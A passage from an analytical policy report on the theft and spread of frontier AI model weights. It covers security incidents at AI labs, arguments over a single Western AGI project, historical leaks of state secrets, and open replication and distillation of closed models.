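| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Details about GPT-4 | OpenAI says the hacker saw only message channels open to all staff |
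| Google, arrest in March 2024 | An employee | Thousands of pages about Google's AI technology | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the main store of code | OpenAI says that store holds no weights |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors | An executive conference room, with a hidden recorder | OpenAI has no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data |
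| Anthropic, October 2026 | The security company Cathedral Systems | By its own account, channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models | Anthropic says the data included business contacts and basic account records |

OpenAI's security team found a recorder in a conference room on September 30. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On October 9, federal agents arrested an employee, an engineer and Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he planned to place more recorders around the office, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Reuters reported that a member of the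 Saudi royal family had often been in touch with him and wanted to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer denies any foreign subterfuge, and the allegations are unproven.

OpenAI's assurance about weights, code and customer data doesn't cover conversations, which the device was built to record. Conversations in that room could have included research plans and whatever officials had told the company. A single project run with the government would hold many more such meetings, so this case gives a little support to the idea that concentration creates a more valuable target.

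The Google case also concerned knowledge about building AI systems rather than a finished model. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal* lists seven categories of trade secrets and seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked after the developer shared the weights, Meta with outside researchers and Mistral with a customer. A project that lets partners hold copies of its weights depends on their security as well as its own.

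The public record probably misses the most serious thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions are public because the intruders were security companies that announced them. The lack of a known theft of model weights from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is therefore only modest evidence that no state has stolen them.

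### One perimeter or a richer prize

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the security arguments on both sides. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single Western AGI project would merge the leading companies' efforts, almost certainly under the US government.

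The argument that a single project would be safer is that merging leaves fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more money for defence than any one company, and probably access to the government's best protection.

On the other hand, a single project might motivate more serious attacks, which are harder to stop, and earlier ones, which would leave less time to prepare. If the government merged the laboratories in 2027, foreign intelligence services would have their target immediately, while the strongest defences might not exist until 2028 or 2029. An early theft might do less damage because the stolen model would be weaker, but that is reassuring only if strong defences arrive before models become dangerous.

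Hadshar and Davidson also observe that some exposure grows with the size of a project rather than the number of projects. Every employee and building is a possible way in. If three companies with 500 employees each merged into one project with 4,000, there would be fewer security systems but nearly three times as many people who might leak.

### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in any year, and that these risks are independent. Each company has a 90% chance of avoiding theft that year, so the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance that at least one company's weights are stolen.

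By this measure, a single project is safer only if its yearly risk of losing its weights is below 34%, so it could be three times as likely to lose them as any one of the companies and still be an improvement. More generally, if there are *n* projects with a risk of *p* each, the single project's risk has to stay below 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This limit is a smaller multiple of *p* when security is poor. With four companies at 1% each, the single project could have nearly four times the risk of one company and still be safer. At 40% each, it could have only about twice the risk.

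If thieves redirect all their attempts from several companies to a single project, the project reduces the risk of theft only if its defences make each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose that four companies each face one serious attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one company is robbed in a year is 34%. A single project that faces all four attempts and is no better defended runs the same risk. If its defences cut each attempt's chance of success to 5%, the risk would fall to about 19%, and the thieves would have to make more than eight attempts a year to push it back above 34%.

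It is hard to say whether merging the laboratories would provoke that much more effort. A foreign government that already treats them as top-priority targets can do little more. A government that is holding back might start a top-priority operation, which could raise the risk of theft more than twice as many ordinary attempts would.

RAND's security levels suggest that a merger would increase the risk of theft most at level 4, where the defences would stop most ordinary state operations but not the top-priority one that the merger provoked. At level 3, ordinary state operations would probably succeed anyway, so provoking a bigger one would change little. A project at level 5 would probably withstand both kinds of operation. A new national project could easily spend its first few years at level 4.

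### Shared suppliers, shared staff and weak companies

The companies' risks are not really independent, because the companies buy chips, software and cloud services from many of the same suppliers. A thief who got in through one of these suppliers could steal several companies' weights at once. The table below keeps each company's yearly risk at 10% and varies how much of that risk comes from a shared source.

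| Share of each company's risk that comes from a common supplier | Chance that at least one of four loses its weights | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0.01% |
| About half | 24% | About 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Shared suppliers make it less likely that at least one of the four companies is robbed in a given year, so a single project has to be safer to improve on them. If half of each company's risk came from shared suppliers, the project's annual risk would have to stay below 24% instead of 34%. The project would probably buy from the same suppliers, so merging wouldn't remove the shared part of the risk. But shared suppliers also make it much more likely that thieves rob all four companies at once.

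Shared staff have a similar effect on weights, since one dishonest person who has worked for two companies could damage both. Training methods are a different problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people see all of it, as the central principle for protecting them. Keeping companies separate divides knowledge crudely, although researchers who change jobs take some of it with them. A merged project would have to build the divisions deliberately. According to the people Reuters spoke to, anyone at OpenAI who could read the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. If a national project adopted the same habits, a single insider could learn the methods of every company that had merged into it.

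Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If a thief would be satisfied with any leading model, this is roughly right but slightly understates the risk. Suppose three companies each have a 5% yearly risk of losing their weights and a careless fourth has a 25% risk. The chance that at least one loses its weights in a year is then about 36%, higher than the fourth company's own risk. Raising that company's security to the others' standard would cut the total to about 19% without a merger.

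Developers probably differ a good deal in how careful they are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in tests of safeguards against misuse, two of four leading models held up, while the other two could be broken for under $300 each. This suggests that the weakest company could be much less secure than the best, though the tests don't measure how well companies guard their weights.

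The objection matters less if the weakest company's models are well behind the others'. A thief who wants the best model has to rob the company that has it. Concentration would then remove companies that the most ambitious thieves had little interest in robbing, while leaving their main target in place.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

On security alone, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal but that more people would badly want them. They can't tell which effect is larger. They think centralization is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have a stronger motive to try.

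They also weigh security against a single project's effects on racing and on the concentration of power. A single project would end racing between Western companies, though regulation might have tempered that racing anyway. Its effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling the companies' computing power could increase the American lead, but China might centralize too, and a large bureaucracy might slow the American project down. A single project would also concentrate power. It would remove competitors with the expertise to expose malpractice, reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, and have close ties to the government.

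They think nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good or bad. Their tentative best guess is that it would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power. They think how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are.

That best guess depends partly on whether the US government can and will provide or require strong security for several companies. They list this as one of the main ways they could be wrong, since good enough security might be possible only for a single project. If the reports about level 3 are right, the government had not secured the companies this well two years later. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, was still arguing then that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". That weakens their case for several projects, but a single project would depend on the same government, which might be no quicker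 to secure it.

Some technical evidence suggests that several projects could each be well protected. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, developers could use proven technology to build data centres that run models under very strict protection today, and a design that works once can be copied. But such centres have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which suits national security work better than selling a service to millions of customers.

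Centralization may also happen without anyone deciding it is wise, though Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it is inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of projects, but there would be room for at least two if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. The government could work through contracts and partnerships instead of a merger. Regulators could stop the leading project from pulling permanently ahead, for instance by making it offer cheap access to its models or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation.

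The last proposal would reduce the concentration of power but would also put weights in more places where thieves could reach them. The same applies to their suggestion that a single project let many companies adapt and sell its models, unless the weights stayed inside the project. A single project would be hardest to rob if it shared and sold nothing, but it would then also hold the most concentrated power.

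A project like that would be well protected against criminals, and China would be the most likely thief. A Chinese theft could cost the United States its lead and speed up the race between the two countries. But a state has good reason to keep stolen weights to itself. Unless the weights later leaked from China too, the theft would be more likely to produce a second concentrated project than the widespread misuse at the end of the second path.

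## What happened when secret state programmes leaked

A foreign government's theft of a leading AI model would lead to widespread harm only if the capability spread beyond that government. Leaked secrets have spread to different degrees in the past. The Soviet Union obtained plans for the atomic bomb and kept them largely to itself. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a European company and later sold the technology to at least three states. An unidentified group published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency, and attackers were using them around the world within a month.

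| | Atomic bomb plans | Centrifuge designs | NSA hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the programme | 1940s | Mid-1970s | By 2016 |
| First known recipient | Soviet Union | Pakistan | Hackers linked to China, then the Shadow Brokers |
| Later recipients | China, in part, through Soviet aid | Iran, Libya, North Korea | Anyone with an internet connection |
| What a recipient still needed | Uranium mines, reactors and a weapons laboratory | An enrichment plant | A computer |

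### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States with British and Canadian help. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official American history, no German or Japanese spy got inside the project. Soviet intelligence did much better, mostly because sympathisers volunteered.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, began passing British research to the Soviet Union in late 1941. From 1944 to 1946 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. Neither man knew that the other was a spy. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

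Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet project are between one and two years. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution in that range, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that four men together had saved at least 18 months. OSTI gives at least 12 to 18 months. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Georgii Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, accepted "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Flerov had his colleagues' reputation to defend and the committee had a security failure to explain, so the overlap between their figures is reassuring.

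The Soviet Union needed more than the plans to build a bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year. He thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

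The Soviet government also kept the information it had stolen secret. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the project's scientific work, could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, and they credited his intuition. Even so, the Soviet government shared some of its nuclear knowledge with China in the 1950s, before the two countries fell out. China tested a bomb in 1964.

Secrecy can itself reveal a programme. In 1942 Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him. An AI project that abruptly stopped publishing might alert its rivals in the same way.

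### How the spy scares tightened control

Washington began responding to the espionage with lasting controls before it knew about Fuchs or Hall. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, defected in 1945 and exposed a spy ring. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked the story to the press in February 1946. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that Groves was not especially worried by the Canadian ring, but that the news badly damaged the lobby against secrecy.

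Congress was then considering a fairly liberal bill on atomic energy. The scare over the leak led it to add strict controls, although the leak itself had worried the man in charge very little. In April senators added a sweeping secrecy clause, and in June the House added FBI checks on everyone with access to the secrets and a maximum penalty of death for spying. Truman signed the law in August, and its special category of nuclear secrets still exists eighty years later.

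The 1946 law also ended the exchange of atomic information with Britain. Britain had already decided in 1941 that it wanted a bomb, so the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History goes too far in saying that the law forced Britain to develop its own, which it tested in 1952. But the law did end a partnership and leave Britain to work separately, which is one way that tighter control can increase the number of states with the bomb.

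Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and in March Truman ordered an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) conclude in *The H-Bomb* that the case definitely influenced that order. But Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb was wrong and would have wasted Soviet effort. Truman was responding to what people believed had leaked. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviet Union learned far more from the fallout of the first American test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, in 1952, although Soviet physicists later said they had learned little from it.

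### Khan's network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that was developing centrifuges for Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, bombs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan's questions and reported him. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman later lost his job. Khan left for Pakistan in late 1975 and used Urenco's designs and his knowledge of its suppliers to set up an enrichment plant there.

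The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because Pakistan would not put the plant under international safeguards, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Washington resumed the aid within a few years because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan's first major foreign customer was Iran, in 1987, about twelve years after he left the Netherlands. The centrifuge he sold to Iran and Libya was based on a Urenco design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. North Korea paid in missile technology, a physicist says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*. Egypt, Iraq and Syria reportedly turned him down. Libya also bought warhead drawings, which diplomats thought had probably originated in China and reached Libya through Pakistan,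 according to the Taipei Times (2004). If they were right, a weapon design that China shared with Pakistan was later sold to Libya.

Libya is the best evidence that a recipient may do nothing with a dangerous secret. It told the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that it had received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002 and had never checked whether they were useful. Arab News reported that by 2008 the agency had found Libya's capabilities unsuited to making weapon components. But Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges before it renounced its programme in December 2003. A few years later, Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thought Libya could have had a bomb by then, presumably if it had continued the programme.

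Fitzpatrick also blames the network for the crisis over Iran's enrichment programme and for the collapse of a 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production. Iran's programme led to Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, almost four decades after the first sale. The harm has been considerable, even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon that can be traced to Khan.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The government pardoned him, kept him under house arrest and refused to let foreign investigators question him. In April the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons to non-state groups and to control its exports. These measures seem to have stopped most of the sellers. Fitzpatrick found that none of about 40 named associates was still in the business, though some might be lying low. He also said that Iran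 had built its own supply network, at least as large as Khan's, according to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*.

According to a 2008 report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the inspectors were most disturbed to find that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread. The Swiss government destroyed files it had seized from one family of suppliers, but it could not know how many other copies existed.

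### The NSA's hacking tools

The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members nobody has publicly identified, appeared in August 2016 and offered to auction hacking tools taken from the NSA. Few people bid. On April 14, 2017, the group published a large batch of the tools for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had used the flaw for years without telling Microsoft.

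WannaCry, which locked computers and demanded payment, began spreading on May 12 using EternalBlue. It infected more than 300,000 computers within days, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the losses at up to $4 billion, though other estimates were in the hundreds of millions. On June 27 NotPetya, which destroyed data while pretending to hold it for ransom, began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so the leaked tool did not cause all of that damage.

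Publication made the tools available to anyone, but the American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. States therefore did the most damage, and Russia, at least, could probably have mounted a serious attack without the NSA's tools. Criminals also used EternalBlue, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, so most victims were organisations that had not yet installed it.

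The leak did not lead to controls like those of 1946. Courts imprisoned one NSA employee and one contractor for taking secret files home, though prosecutors did not accuse either of supplying the Shadow Brokers. In September 2017 the government banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from federal computers, amid reports that Russian hackers had used it to find NSA files on the employee's home computer. In November the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. A bill to put such a process into law failed. Agencies could still stockpile flaws, and the government placed no new restrictions on the public.

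One possible reason is that a tighter law would have restrained the agency that lost the tools, whereas secrecy in 1946 strengthened the institutions that already held the secret. A government running a national AI project would have the same reason to respond to a leak by restricting outsiders.

### One more holder, or many

Two groups appear to have obtained some of the same NSA hacking tools, and the worldwide damage came only after one of them published the tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers linked to China had used versions of some of the tools from March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the hackers had probably captured the tools during an NSA attack on their own systems. The hackers used them against a small number of organisations, and nobody outside noticed for years.

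A thief who keeps a secret at first may later sell or publish it, which can spread it to many others. Pakistan acquired centrifuges for its own bomb, and more than a decade passed before Khan sold the technology abroad. Whether Pakistan's leaders approved the sales is still disputed. Each government that obtains a secret also has employees, allies and suppliers whose interests may differ from its own.

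The effect of a leak depends as much on what recipients must still build as on how many of them there are. Fuchs's information was useless without mines and reactors, and Libya's drawings without enriched uranium, but EternalBlue was ready to use. This is also why a handful of states took decades to benefit from Khan's theft, while someone launched WannaCry only four weeks after EternalBlue leaked.

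### Which of these an AI theft would resemble

States are the most capable thieves of a leading model's weights and also the least likely to publish them, because they would have the same reasons as the Soviet Union to keep them secret. Publishing the weights would arm a state's own enemies and criminals, reveal the theft, and give up whatever advantage the model provided over other countries.

Using the weights would be much more like using the hacking tools. Anyone with a copy would need some expensive servers, which a company can buy or rent, but not a whole industry. If a state stole a model, one careless contractor, or one intelligence officer who wanted to sell a copy, would be enough to make it available to everyone. Software companies could repair the particular flaws the model found, but no equivalent of Microsoft's fix could remove its general abilities.

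This danger lasts only while the stolen weights are better than openly available models. Suppose the thief's government has a 10% chance each year of letting the weights reach the public. If open models matched the stolen one after six months, roughly the present lag, the chance of a leak before then would be about 5%. If they took five years, it would be about 41%. Leaks from a state thief therefore add little to the risk while developers keep publishing strong open models. They would add much more if governments had stopped developers from publishing such models, because the stolen weights would then remain better than anything criminals could download.

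An insider might behave differently from a foreign spy service. Fuchs, Hall and Khan all had legitimate access to the secrets they took, as the sender of the anthrax letters probably did to the spores. Hall said in the 1990s that he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons, so concentration was part of his motive. In 1944 the obvious way to break that monopoly was to help the one rival that could build a bomb. Someone with the same worry about a single AI project could post its weights online for everyone, if they could get that much data past the project's security. A criminal might also publish the weights if nobody paid, as the Shadow Brokers did. Meta's model spread through public file-sharing in 2023, within about a week of its release to researchers.

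### Leaks and secrets that nobody hears about

These three cases are famous because the secrets got out, so they can't show how often secret programmes leak. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Bletchley Park in England worked on breaking German codes. Germany didn't find out during the war, and the British public learned of it only in the 1970s. But John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union, which used them without revealing that it had them. He also probably gave Moscow its first news of the atomic bomb programme.

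Leaks look more inevitable than they are because some successful secrets remain unknown. Some quiet thefts also remain unknown, which makes leaks look rarer than they are and makes thefts that spread widely look more typical. The committee that assessed the damage from atomic espionage in 1951 named four men but not Hall, whose spying became public only in the 1990s. OSTI lists several more spies known only by code names. A theft that ends in publication is almost impossible to miss, so the proportion of thefts that spread widely is probably lower than these cases suggest.

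Nuclear weapons allow a partial check on this bias, because tests are hard to hide. Eighty years after the Manhattan Project, nine states are believed to have the bomb, despite the spies and Khan's sales. But the number has stayed low in large part because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and someone with a copy of an AI model's weights would face no obstacle of that size.

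## Open replication of closed language models

A closed model's abilities can spread without theft or leaks if outsiders build a similar model and publish the weights. People have done this repeatedly since 2019. Several early builders said they were reacting to a developer's decision to withhold a model. The developers of the strongest recent open models have mostly given other reasons, and they would probably have built them anyway. Every copy also appeared later than an official release could have. The record is therefore weaker evidence that centralization leads to proliferation than the number of copies suggests.

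### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI published four sizes in stages, from 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February to 1.5 billion in November.

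Students at two universities copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. They wanted to show that "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" could copy it.

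The Brown students adapted published code from another model and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. Their copy had the full 1.5 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets. They argued that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

The copy came out about three months before OpenAI released its own model of that size. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because "motivated actors can still replicate results". They found little evidence of misuse but warned that state groups would be hard to observe.

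The students' training data stayed in use longer than their model. OpenAI never published the data it had used, so the students had assembled a substitute from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Facebook's researchers used this dataset to train a model called RoBERTa, and the dataset had about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

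### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, then sold access to the model without publishing the weights. That July a group of volunteers formed EleutherAI to make a public copy. Leahy was one of the founders, and most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) say in *EleutherAI* that they wanted a comparable model to be available for "public use, study, and scrutiny", so that its dangers would not stay hidden.

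EleutherAI published GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in 2021, then GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in February 2022. GPT-NeoX was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, small enough to run on two high-end gaming graphics cards.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued that keeping model weights private would not prevent misuse, and they wanted outside researchers to be able to study safety. They also argued that companies and governments rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. That last argument was reasonable for a 2022 model, but it is much weaker for a model that could help one person make a pathogen and so do harm on a scale that used to require a state.

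Meta's researchers followed in May 2022 with a set of models called OPT. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that restricted access to large models had slowed work on problems such as bias and toxicity. Their largest model had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3. When given no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three, and it fell further behind when given examples. Meta published the versions with up to 66 billion parameters but gave out the largest only on request, mainly to researchers.

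BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was the first model of GPT-3's size from this movement that anyone could download. Its model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), is dated July 6, 2022. More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project that built it, and the French state provided the computing. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) objected that developers frequently kept large models from the public, that only rich organisations could afford to train them, and that most of the models worked mainly in English. BLOOM covers 46 human languages, a goal an open GPT-3 would not have met.

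Open models as large as GPT-3 were still less capable than closed ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) found that closed and restricted models beat open ones on all its core tests, although OPT, BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM had greatly narrowed the gap within a year. Meanwhile, OpenAI had improved GPT-3 with further training, so the open copies were catching up with an older version.

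### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced its next family of models, LLaMA, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the weights were still easy to find.

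The leak mattered because LLaMA was efficient. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tasks, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The volunteers and academics who tried to rebuild GPT-3 had needed about two years, while Meta's restriction on LLaMA lasted a week.

LLaMA's leak is poor evidence that keeping models closed provokes people to copy them, because Meta was already sharing the weights widely and nobody knows the leaker's motive. Two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 to criticise Meta's safeguards, but a month later the company released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most businesses to use. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little in sales by giving models away, and free models put pressure on competitors who charge for theirs.

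### DeepSeek-R1 and Open-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of the same kind.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes how DeepSeek trained the model from a general one it had already built. DeepSeek gave the general model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek repeated the process with some examples and further training to make them clearer.

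DeepSeek's stated aim was to develop reasoning with less human labelling, an aim unrelated to OpenAI's secrecy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing the company's work earned it respect and helped it attract talent.

*Open-R1*, an announcement by Hugging Face researchers, rated R1 as good as o1 or better. But an independent study, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), tested how well models could discover new elements by combining ones they already had, and R1 did nearly as well as people but worse than o1.

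DeepSeek had published R1's method and weights, so anyone could download the model, but withholding the training data and code was enough to prompt Hugging Face to announce Open-R1. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) reports that the company planned to duplicate R1 completely and make every component public. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* project page reports more modest progress, with models trained on one of its datasets matching DeepSeek's smaller models, which were less capable than R1.

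Meyer (2025) reports in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that one of the company's researchers expected DeepSeek's innovations to lead to reasoning agents small enough to run on people's own computers and phones.

### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It pays to send the model many thousands of questions, then trains its own model to produce similar responses.

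Distillation is routine when a developer has the right to use both models. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 this way. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The project cost less than $600 and produced a chatbot called Alpaca, which followed instructions far better than LLaMA had. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models.

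The student model still needs its own general training. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 16 billion tokens, about 4% of the 366 billion that BLOOM's developers trained it on. A developer can't build a leading model with these answers alone, but it can use them late in training to teach particular skills, such as programming.

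### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges, with Moonshot responsible for over 3.4 million of the exchanges. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts.

On July 16, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open language model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reports that K3 beat the closed model GPT-5.5 on several tests but trailed the best American models. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights on July 27, and later evaluations treat K3 as an open model.

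Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched between several routes to American models to avoid detection. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from sale to China.

Some public evidence pointed the same way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive at best, because a model could also pick up that habit from Claude's conversations on the public web. But Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

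The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic sold access to it for three days in June before switching it off, and for about two weeks in July before K3's unveiling. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but most of K3's ability must have come from other sources, which might include older Claude models.

In September Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, as The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* recounts. Anthropic found 5,380 fake accounts, mostly linked to Singapore and Japan because it doesn't allow access from China. In one case Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 questions. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot had then trained Kimi on the answers, and said that DeepSeek and Xiaomi had done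 similar things.

Anthropic's claim about forwarded questions is better supported than its claim about training, because it can see the requests that reach its servers but can't watch Moonshot train a model.

China's commerce ministry had already said that accusations of industrial distillation had no factual or legal basis, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware reported that several Chinese developers also deny that they owe their progress to distillation. OpenAI had similarly accused DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that text from the web would have included some AI-generated material.

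### The July letter

K3's release led some people in Washington to consider restricting Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded on July 24 with an open letter defending open-weight AI. Park (2026), in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the first group of about 25 signatories. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but still not Anthropic.

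Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a case for open weights that goes beyond cyber defence. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies use advanced AI without paying the highest prices for every task, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They say that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They concede that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace.

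The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing, invest in shared training data and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal measures against unlawful copying. These positions suit Nvidia and many other signatories commercially. Microsoft rents out computers that run open models, and many of the smaller companies build products on cheap models.

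The signatories are partly reacting to concentration, since they don't want a few suppliers to control prices and access. But they are also companies that would profit from open models even in a market with many closed suppliers.

### Whether the June shutdown moved anyone to open models

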